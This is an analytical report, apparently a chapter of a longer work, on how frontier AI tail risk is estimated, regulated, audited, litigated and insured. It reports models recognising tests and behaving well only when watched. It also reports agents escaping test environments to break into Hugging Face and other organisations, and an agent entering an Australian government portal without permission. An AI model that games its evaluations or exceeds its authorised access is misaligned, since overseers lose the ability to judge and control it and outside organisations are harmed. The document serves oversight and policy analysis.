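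Test results are even weaker evidence when models can recognise that they are being tested. Suppose a developer thinks before testing that there is a 2% chance its model would sabotage its work, and that the test catches 90% of such models. A clean result lowers the chance to about 0.2%. If a dangerous model recognises the test 80% of the time and behaves well whenever it does, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 1.6%.

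Developers have tried to get around models' ability to recognise tests by looking inside the models. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to indicate it was being tested, and it behaved worse in some tests. Anthropic argues that its assessment process as a whole holds up even if models recognise some tests. It also concedes in its policy that it cannot make guarantees about a technology that may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

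Anthropic's main response to calls for numerical estimates is that the science is too young. Its 2023 policy, however, called for tests with a numerical safety margin, so that a model trained with up to six times as much effective computing power would still be below the threshold. A year later, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin and that its methods could not predict the margin with confidence. It added that such predictions might become necessary. It now also finds it harder to rule out that a model has crossed its AI research threshold, and says that doing so takes more subjective judgment than it would like.

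Although this is a fair reason not to publish a single precise figure, it only weakly justifies publishing just a word, because a developer could give a range instead. A wide range would show readers how little the developer knew. When Anthropic changed its risk estimate from "very low" to "low", outsiders could not tell whether it thought the risk had risen by a tenth or a hundredfold, which a range for each estimate would have shown.

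Outside reviewers can at least check a developer's reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, saw unpublished material for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It did not think Anthropic's February report adequately supported the company's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's criticism does not show that the risk was high. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of such reports but came to value them, because Anthropic disclosed alarming details in August that it could have kept to itself. He adds that this judgment assumes Anthropic did not leave out the worst details.

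Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic's trust can also ask for one. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their disagreements, but Anthropic chooses them, subject to the trust's approval. Ziosi and colleagues warn that in many early audits of AI systems, the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results.

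## What developers must report to governments and outside auditors

No law required developers to publish safety frameworks or risk reports until California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) began requiring it of the largest developers on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law also requires yearly outside audits from 2028. The European Union regulates the same companies under its AI Act.

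### What the laws count as a catastrophe

The three states share one definition. The enacted California text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

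This definition leaves out some very large losses. The $300 billion disaster in the earlier example is 300 times the dollar threshold, but it might not qualify. If a coding agent introduced an ordinary bug that shut down a core technology platform, as in Trout's example, the loss would not qualify, because a bug is not a weapon, a crime or an escape. A cyberattack that criminals directed at every step probably wouldn't either, since humans were supervising the model. And if one fault cost a thousand businesses $2 million each, a court might treat it as a thousand separate incidents, even though the losses total $2 billion.

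The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has it. That is a tenth of the computing power that brings a model under the state laws. The Act sets no threshold in deaths or money. A voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out what developers should do, and a company can follow it to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

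### The four regimes compared

The New York column follows the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois column combines the version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* with DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), which describes the law the governor signed in July.

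| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from January 2028 | August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
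| Regular risk reports | Summary of risk from internal use, normally every three months | The same | The same | A report on each model by the time of its release, under the code |
| What the public sees | Frameworks and model reports, with redactions | The same | The same, plus redacted audit reports | Summaries, where they help to assess or reduce the risk |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is higher |

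In all three states, a developer has only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The full duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents, but the main fines apply only to large ones. A developer that had raised billions from investors but had almost no revenue could therefore ignore the deadline without facing those fines, however capable its model was.

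The summaries of internal use are the most novel of these records. Developers use their newest models on their own research for weeks or months before selling access to them, so a dangerous failure could happen before there is a public model report. In California, a developer can choose a different reasonable schedule for the summaries, but in New York the state's office has to agree to it. The laws require a developer to summarise "any assessment" it has made but don't specify what the assessment must contain, so it need not include a probability.

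The EU code goes further by asking signatories to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm from each systemic risk. They may give the estimate in words, however, so a rating such as "very low" could be enough. Unlike the state agencies, the Commission can demand access to a model, evaluate it and appoint outside experts to help.

### Which incidents a developer has to report

The states call a reportable event a "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

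- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

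If the agent in the earlier example, which breaks into another company's systems on 20 September, does $40 million of damage and hurts nobody, its developer probably doesn't have to tell any of the three states unless the agent also deceived the developer. The gap that Anthropic found in its classifiers after eleven months wouldn't count as an incident by itself either, because a broken safeguard doesn't count until something worse follows.

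These omissions make tail risks harder to estimate. Disasters are too rare for a count of them to show how likely they are, so near misses are often the best evidence. Aviation authorities collect reports of near collisions for this reason. A state that receives reports only of deaths, injuries, billion-dollar losses and deceptive models will have very few events to learn from.

The deadlines also depend on what the developer knows, so none starts until someone notices the problem. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an internal investigation.

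### Fines and revenue

Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025. The largest fine for a single violation compares with that as follows:

- California: $1 million ÷ $4.6 billion = 0.02%, or about two hours of revenue.
- New York and Illinois, for a repeat violation: $3 million ÷ $4.6 billion = 0.07%, or about six hours.
- European Union: 3% × $4.6 billion = $138 million, or about eleven days.

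In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of about $3 million every 23 minutes. State fines apply to each violation separately, but 20 first violations in California would still cost less than half a percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. New York originally planned maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The larger would have been about two days of Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

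These fines apply when a developer fails to report, makes misleading statements or breaks its own framework. They don't compensate victims of a disaster, who would have to sue under other laws. New York and Illinois both rule out private lawsuits based on a breach of their reporting acts.

A company can also lower its own standard. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework but lets it rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and still comply with the law. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. An attorney general would struggle to prove that a "low" rating was false if the developer had never said what probability "low" meant.

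### Outside audits in Illinois

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits. An early draft of California's SB 53 would have required them from 2030, to give the auditing profession time to grow, but lawmakers removed the requirement before passing the bill. New York also dropped its audit requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

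From 1 January 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The bill lets the auditor read unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act, along with any other materials the auditor reasonably needs. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has departed from the rules, and how good its internal controls are.

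The developer gets the audit report first. It has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy redacted to remove trade secrets and anything that could endanger security, and it sends the state the same redacted copy. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version, so the regulator may know less about the audit than the developer does.

The audit also covers only whether a developer complied with its own framework. An auditor could truthfully report that the developer had run every test in the framework, even if those tests could not detect the most serious failures. Confirming compliance is still useful, because until now outsiders have mostly had to take a developer's word that it followed its own rules.

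Other governments are considering similar schemes. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license the organisations that audit frontier developers, and Virginia has told its officials to study the idea.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI voluntarily promised some of this in an accord they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. Nobody can enforce it in court. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October, according to Gizmodo, he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

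Earlier that month, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had called for embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a developer. He committed Anthropic to admitting them whatever its rivals did, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could follow a model from training to release and see problems that outsiders would miss on a yearly visit. But if the company chooses the evaluator, decides what the evaluator may see and can end the contract at will, the evaluator has little protection when the findings are unwelcome.

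Investors can learn little from either promise until they know who the auditors and evaluators are, what access they have, and whether they can publish criticism without the company's consent.

### How a safety audit differs from a financial audit

Financial auditors work from accounting standards that thousands of companies share, so they agree on what a liability is even when they disagree about a difficult estimate. The Illinois bill requires safety auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but such standards barely exist for frontier AI. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call the standards for work between developers and outside assessors "nascent".

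Accounts also give an auditor a list of transactions to sample. If a company has tens of thousands of invoices and she checks 299 at random without finding a false one, she can be 95% confident, by the formula used earlier for clean years, that fewer than 1% are false. A safety auditor who runs 299 tests on a model and sees no dangerous behaviour can't draw the same conclusion about its use in the world, because nobody has a complete list of the situations it will meet, and her tests cover only those that somebody thought of. Even a true failure rate of 1% could be disastrous if attackers can keep trying until they succeed.

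A financial auditor can ask a bank to confirm how much money a company holds, but an auditor of a frontier model must rely on the developer for most of the evidence, which is stored on the developer's own computers. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access to private information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

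In both kinds of audit, the company being audited normally pays, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The Illinois ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't remove that reason. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also propose a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has overseen the auditors of US listed companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

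To show how much trust an audit deserves, they sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and mainly covers particular systems | The best of current practice, and their proposed minimum |
| AAL-2 | More private information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of the whole company | Their near-term goal for the leading developers |
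| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Even a leading developer that met the near-term goal of an AAL-2 audit could mislead its auditor about something important. Such an audit would be better at catching carelessness and exaggeration than determined concealment.

Some of the paper's 48 authors, including Trout, work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and could gain from more auditing. But the paper also describes what current audits can't do, which does little to promote them.

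They also warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They propose combining occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring and extra checks after a new release or a serious incident. Illinois requires one audit a year, so by the time a report is public, the developer may have replaced the models it covers.

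### What stays confidential

Together these laws will produce information that investor filings don't have to contain. Reports under SB 53 concern deaths and damage to anyone, rather than the harm to shareholders that a prospectus describes. State officials will also learn about unreleased models that developers use internally, and will hear about critical incidents within days.

Investors and the public will see little of this information because all three states exempt incident reports and summaries of internal use from their public-records laws. California's legislature justified its exemption by arguing that disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That concern is reasonable for a precise account of how a safeguard failed, which could help the next attacker, but it applies less well to a simple count of failures.

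The states will publish anonymised totals once a year. California's first report is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Because there are so few large developers, officials may have to leave out details that would identify the company. A total of zero would prove little, because it would cover only one year at a few developers.

None of the four regimes requires a developer to report whether it could pay for the damage it might cause. New York and Illinois will require large developers to file a statement before they operate a frontier model in the state. In that statement, a privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, but it does not have to disclose how much insurance it has.

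## What incidents, lawsuits and pauses have cost so far

State officials keep incident reports confidential, so most of what the public knows about failures at AI developers in 2026 comes from company announcements, outside researchers and lawsuits. Many of these accounts are detailed, but few include a figure for the financial cost.

### Who was harmed and what anyone paid

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when a large group of agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained limited private data and copied some private test material to a public page. They also got into OpenAI's research systems and an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another AI platform. Hugging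 Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and told the public the next day.

The best-known figure attached to the break-in is the $100 million worth of computing power that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to provide so that researchers could build better defences. He also asked for full records of what the agents had done. Jacobs notes in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request. The sum is about what OpenAI spent in a day in 2025, and Delangue did not present it as an estimate of the damage. Whatever Hugging Face spent on its investigation and repairs is in its own accounts, and Nvidia has since bought the company.

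The news led other developers to search their own records. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reported that Google and Meta then found break-outs of their own, but gives no cost for any of them.

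The Australian case took the longest to become public. In mid-June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines. When a request for data failed, it entered an old government portal without permission and copied unpublished statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance system. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI noticed the breach on 11 August, about eight weeks later. The company waited 30 days before telling the government, in an email to a general inbox for reporting security flaws. Australians learned of the breach later in September.

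The statistics were totals that identified nobody, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese at first said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). By November, HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the agent had broken no existing law and that the police had opened no investigation. OpenAI apologised and seems unlikely to pay anything. The larger expense may be the new AI regulator that Australia plans to set up, which Jose describes in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Taxpayers and the developers it supervises would share that expense, and no one would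 record it as a cost of the Medicare breach.

### Costs that look like ordinary spending

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused part of the training of models it meant to release, held back its largest planned training run and moved staff to security and safety. It says this took "substantial engineering effort, at significant cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure. In September, another agent escaped a test environment and reached the internet. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and abandoned the model involved. It also shelved the planned October release of a separate model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said this was because the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised.

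Each of these decisions cost money, but a reader would struggle to find the cost in OpenAI's accounts. Suppose a developer rents $200 million of computing power a week for training and pauses training for two weeks. It still owes $400 million for those weeks and records the same research expense as if training had continued. If it finds other useful work for half of the computers, the pause wastes only $200 million, but the accounts look the same.

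A developer can also abandon a model without reporting a separate loss. When a carmaker gives up on a half-built factory, it has to write down the factory's value on its balance sheet, and investors see a loss with an explanation. AI developers generally treat training as research and deduct its cost as they go, so when they abandon a model, there is nothing left to write down.

The main cost of delaying a release is lost sales, which a company's accounts do not show. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have brought in an extra $100 million a week, a ten-week delay would cost OpenAI $1 billion in revenue. It would lose less profit than that, because it would save the cost of running the model and some customers would use an older model or buy later.

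Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. If each costs $1 million a year in pay and shares, which is a guess, the group costs $150 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at its average rate for the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic was already paying these engineers, so the cost of moving them is the value of what they would otherwise have built, which even Anthropic could only estimate.

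### Why outsiders cannot add up the total

An outsider would need figures from the developers, the organisations their agents broke into, and the governments that investigated to calculate the total cost. Most of them have no duty to publish these figures, and the list of incidents is also incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had made them public.

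It is also unclear which costs to include. OpenAI tightened its security partly because of the break-in and partly because its next model, Astra, was better at hacking, so it would have had to spend some of the money even without the break-in. Adding costs together can also count the same harm twice. In the example of the two-week pause, the developer would have paid the $400 million for computing anyway, so if the pause delays a model that would have earned $1 billion, the pause costs the company $1 billion, not $1.4 billion.

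Share prices are not an easy way to measure what incidents cost. The companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $600 billion in market value on 14 and 15 September, after Amodei called for slower AI development, though their shares later recovered. Investors were mainly worried that developers would buy fewer chips, which has little to do with the damage from any incident.

### Lawsuits and inquiries in progress

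Lawsuits usually require someone to put a number on a loss, as in the $1.5 billion Bartz settlement. But most of the newer cases against AI developers haven't reached that stage, and several don't ask for money at all. The table draws on *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* (Hindustan Times), *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) and *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (EPIC).

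| Plaintiff and date | Defendant | Allegation | What the plaintiff wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families and users, from August 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT contributed to suicides, other deaths and delusions | Compensation |
| Florida, June 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and harmed children | Compliance with consumer law and, since September, no new models without outside oversight |
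| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, September 2026 | OpenAI | The Hugging Face break-in violated California's anti-hacking law | An order against unauthorised access, but no damages |
| Eight states, October 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others | Financial penalties, and limits on self-improving models |
| Four advocacy groups, November 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division | The companies knowingly built models that could cause catastrophic harm | An order to stop developing and releasing new models |

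The families' cases are the closest to ordinary liability claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him in planning his suicide. The Independent's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions* describes seven more suits filed that November, four of them over suicides. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve such cases, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In May other parents sued over a fatal overdose that they blame on ChatGPT's medical advice. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is responsible for these deaths. If OpenAI paid $10 million in each of the twelve coordinated cases, the total would be $120 million, less than 1% of its 2025 revenue. The main financial danger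 is the number of similar claims that could follow.

The four advocacy groups argue that the companies "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems" (CBS News, *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*). Their evidence includes executives' public statements, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of a very bad outcome. The groups claim they were harmed because they had to divert resources from other work (Boston 25 News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology makes a similar claim in its case about the Hugging Face break-in, to which Hugging Face is not a party. If judges find that this kind of harm isn't enough to let a group sue, they could dismiss both cases without deciding whether the models are safe.

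Lawsuits that ask for no money could be the most expensive to lose. Anthropic tells investors that new models drive its revenue, so a court order blocking their release could cost it far more than a damages award. Accountants would find such a loss very hard to estimate in advance.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, is also examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Reuters reported on 30 September that an official had confirmed the inquiry, which is not an accusation and may end without a penalty.

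### What incident counts measure

People often use the number of incidents as a measure because no total cost is available. The MIT AI Risk Initiative counted 453 incidents in 2025, about two and a half times the 179 it had counted two years earlier. Its figure for 2024 was 307. Allianz Commercial, a business insurer, used these figures in a November 2026 report that IT-Online summarises.

A count like this depends on how often AI fails, how much people use it and how closely journalists follow it. If the use of AI tripled between 2023 and 2025, incidents per unit of use fell by about 16%. The count also gives a chatbot's embarrassing mistake the same weight as a break-in at another company, and includes only failures that somebody noticed and made public.

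According to Allianz's claims data, AI would not rank among the 20 largest causes of loss for commercial insurers, though businesses that Allianz surveyed ranked it as their second-biggest worry for 2026, up from tenth a year earlier. The claims Allianz is tracking include accidents that allegedly involved faulty AI safety systems in vehicles, and lawsuits by shareholders who accuse executives of misleading them about AI. Allianz thinks these cases could cost the insurance industry around $100 million in total. US investors filed 22 AI-related securities class actions in 2026 up to August, compared with 16 in all of 2025.

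Allianz argues that its figures understate the problem because insurers often record losses involving AI as cyber, product liability or crime claims. That is plausible, although insurers benefit when customers worry about risks they haven't yet insured. Claims data also leave out uninsured losses, and the absence of a disaster from past claims is weak evidence that one won't happen.

### Learning from near misses

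A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but did not. Analysts can use near misses as evidence by estimating how likely each one was to become a disaster, given the protections that were still working. Adding up these probabilities over a year gives the expected number of disasters for that year. US nuclear regulators have used a version of this method since 1979 to estimate how close faults at reactors came to damaging the core.

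If AI developers had 15 near misses in a year, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a severe accident, the expected number of severe accidents would be 15 × 0.001 = 0.015, or a yearly chance of about 1.5%. If each near miss had a one in 100,000 chance instead, the yearly chance would be about 0.015%. The estimate depends more on this probability, which nobody has measured, than on the number of near misses.

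Nuclear engineers can estimate that probability from the measured failure rates of reactor parts. It is harder to say what kept the Hugging Face break-in from becoming something worse. OpenAI believes its current monitor of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running that monitor on these tests. An analyst who assumes the monitor will be on next time will calculate a much lower risk than one who assumes OpenAI will again leave a gap somewhere.

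The break-in supports the idea that small events can warn of larger ones. An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site on 13 May, two months before the break-in, though there is no sign that they got in on that occasion. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several such signs.

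As with AIG's swaps, hindsight makes those signs stand out, and OpenAI has not published a count of similar warnings that led to nothing.

Near misses also help predict a disaster only if they share its causes. Small accidents do not occur in a fixed ratio to large ones, so counting them is not enough to predict large ones. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, claimed in 1931 that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody, but BP's injury rate was improving before the blowout. Likewise, a drop in bad advice from chatbots would be weak evidence that agents are less likely to escape, much weaker than a drop in agents leaving their test environments.

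### From million-dollar losses to billion-dollar ones

Suppose that small and large losses do share causes, and that their sizes follow the power law described earlier, with index α. Among losses of at least $1 million, the share that exceed $1 billion is

(1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000)^(−α) = 1,000^(−α)

If 100 AI incidents a year each cost at least $1 million, which is an invented number, the chance of at least one billion-dollar loss depends heavily on α:

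| α | Share of these losses above $1 billion | Yearly chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 in 126 | 55% |
| 0.8 | 1 in 251 | 33% |
| 1.0 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 1.2 | 1 in 3,981 | 2.5% |
| 1.5 | 1 in 31,623 | 0.3% |

Each 0.1 drop in α doubles the share of losses above $1 billion. If α falls from 1.2 to 0.7 and the number of incidents stays the same, the yearly chance of a loss that large rises from 2.5% to 55%. The same drop would multiply the share of losses above $100 billion by 316.

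An analyst has to estimate α from past losses. With n losses Z₁ to Z_n above a threshold m, the usual estimate is

α = n ÷ [ln(Z₁/m) + … + ln(Z_n/m)]

and its standard error is roughly α divided by the square root of n. If the analyst has 25 losses and calculates α = 1, the 95% range runs from about 0.6 to 1.4. The share of losses above $1 billion could then be anywhere within a range whose top is 250 times its bottom. With 100 losses the factor is about 16, and with 400 it is still 4.

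The cyber losses that Shevchenko and colleagues analysed offer a rough test of extrapolating from a power law. About 700 of them were above $2 million, and about eight were above $1 billion. A power law with α = 0.7, at the top of the published range for cyber losses, predicts nine above $1 billion. With α = 0.6 it predicts 17, and with α = 1 only one or two. So extrapolation can work fairly well with the right α, but the test favours this method, because researchers estimated the published range from data that already included very large cyber losses.

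Nobody can run the same test on MIT's 453 incidents for 2025, because calculating α requires the size of each loss and MIT's figure is only a count. Even with loss sizes, uneven public reporting would distort the estimate. Suppose the true α is 1, and journalists report every billion-dollar loss but only one in ten of the smaller ones. Billion-dollar losses would appear to be about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, which implies an α of 0.67 and exaggerates the danger. Confidential settlements would have the opposite effect by hiding large losses.

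Shared models can also distort loss data. If one flaw in a widely used model costs 1,000 businesses $1 million each, a database that lists each business separately records 1,000 small losses instead of one $1 billion loss. This raises the analyst's estimate of α, so large losses look less likely even though one has just occurred.

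## What insurers will and will not cover

An insurer must price a loss before it happens, so policy prices could reveal something about tail risk that accounts and incident counts don't. This works only if an insurer is willing to sell the policy and prices the AI risk separately from everything else the policy covers.

### How an insurer sets a premium

A premium has to pay for the expected loss, the insurer's expenses, the cost of its capital and a margin for uncertainty. Capital is money that the insurer's owners put at risk so that it can pay in a year with unusually many claims, and they want a return on it. As a formula:

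premium = (expected loss + cost of capital + margin for uncertainty) ÷ (1 − share of the premium spent on expenses)

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses against AI accidents, with a policy limit (the most it will pay) of $50 million each. Every claim uses the whole limit, and the claims are independent. The insurer keeps enough capital to pay all claims in 99.5% of years, which is the standard in European regulation. Its owners want 10% a year on that capital, and expenses take 30% of the premium. Leaving out the margin for uncertainty, each business would pay:

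| Yearly chance of a claim | Expected loss | Cost of capital | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50,000 | $15,000 | $93,000 |
| 1% | $500,000 | $45,000 | $779,000 |
| 10% | $5 million | about $125,000 | $7.3 million |

If each policy has a 1% chance of a claim in a given year, the insurer expects ten claims a year but has to be ready for 19. The nine extra claims would cost $450 million, or $450,000 per policy, and a 10% return on that amount is $45,000 per policy.

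If the insurer knows only that the chance of a claim is somewhere between 0.1% and 10%, it can't set a firm price, because the highest premium is nearly 80 times the lowest. The premium in the middle row would be too low if all three rows are equally likely, because the average chance of a claim is then 3.7% and the expected loss is $1.85 million, almost four times the middle figure. The insurer therefore has to add a large margin for uncertainty, even if the true chance turns out to be 1%.

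Customers often know more about their own risk than the insurer does. A business that is confident its risk is only 0.1% won't pay $1.85 million for cover worth $50,000 a year, but a business with a 10% risk will. If the safer businesses leave, the insurer loses money at any price below $5 million. Economists call this adverse selection. A survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, found more interest in AI cover among firms that used generative AI heavily or had already had a serious incident. This may be a sign of adverse selection, but heavy users may just have more to insure.

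Insurers' pricing formulas for AI are still rough. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests multiplying severity, probability and exposure, adjusting for the type of system, the sector and the risk of many claims at once, then adding a profit margin. Multiplying estimates compounds their errors, as in the cyberattack example. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates an AI insurance market and includes a tail-pricing factor of 2.56 in its premiums, but this factor is a simulation setting, not a result from real claims.

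### Thousands of customers with the same model

The table assumes that claims are independent. Suppose instead that all 1,000 businesses use the same model, and that in 1% of years a flaw in it causes all of them to claim. Each business's expected loss is still $500,000, but the insurer now needs $49.5 billion of capital beyond its expected claims, up from $450 million, and the premium rises tenfold to $7.8 million. Few businesses would pay that premium, and few insurers could raise that much capital.

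Even a weak correlation between customers' losses can make the number of claims much harder for an insurer to predict. When claims average ten a year, the annual number typically differs from that average by about three if claims are independent, but by about 22 if the correlation between any two customers is 0.05.

The 99.5% standard is a form of value at risk, so it can leave out a shared failure entirely. If the flaw has a 0.1% chance of appearing each year, the standard requires no capital for it, and the insurer could charge about $71,000 a policy and go bankrupt the first time the flaw appeared. A low premium may therefore mean only that the disaster is too unlikely to count toward the insurer's required capital.

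As with pooling developers' records, an insurer learns more from having more customers only if the customers' failures are independent. If a flaw would hit all 1,000 businesses together, a year without claims gives the insurer only one year of evidence about that flaw.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon made the same point, telling the Financial Times that insurers could handle one $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims from a single AI provider's mistake, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Insurers usually pass on some of their largest risks to reinsurers, who insure them and rely on disasters in different places being unrelated. If customers of many insurers used the same model, its failure would send claims to the same reinsurers at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* considers this concentration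 on a few models the only truly new obstacle among the AI risks that private insurers struggle to cover.

### OpenAI's cover

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. According to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), the newspaper's sources gave conflicting figures, so $300 million is best read as an upper estimate. That is about three days of OpenAI's 2025 costs, a fifth of the Bartz settlement, and 0.1% of the $300 billion disaster in the earlier example.

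Kalinich said at the time that the insurance industry did not have enough capacity for the companies that provide AI models. Capacity is the amount of capital that insurers will commit to a kind of risk. By contrast, a large company can buy billions of dollars of cover for ordinary property, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Anthropic has since warned its investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

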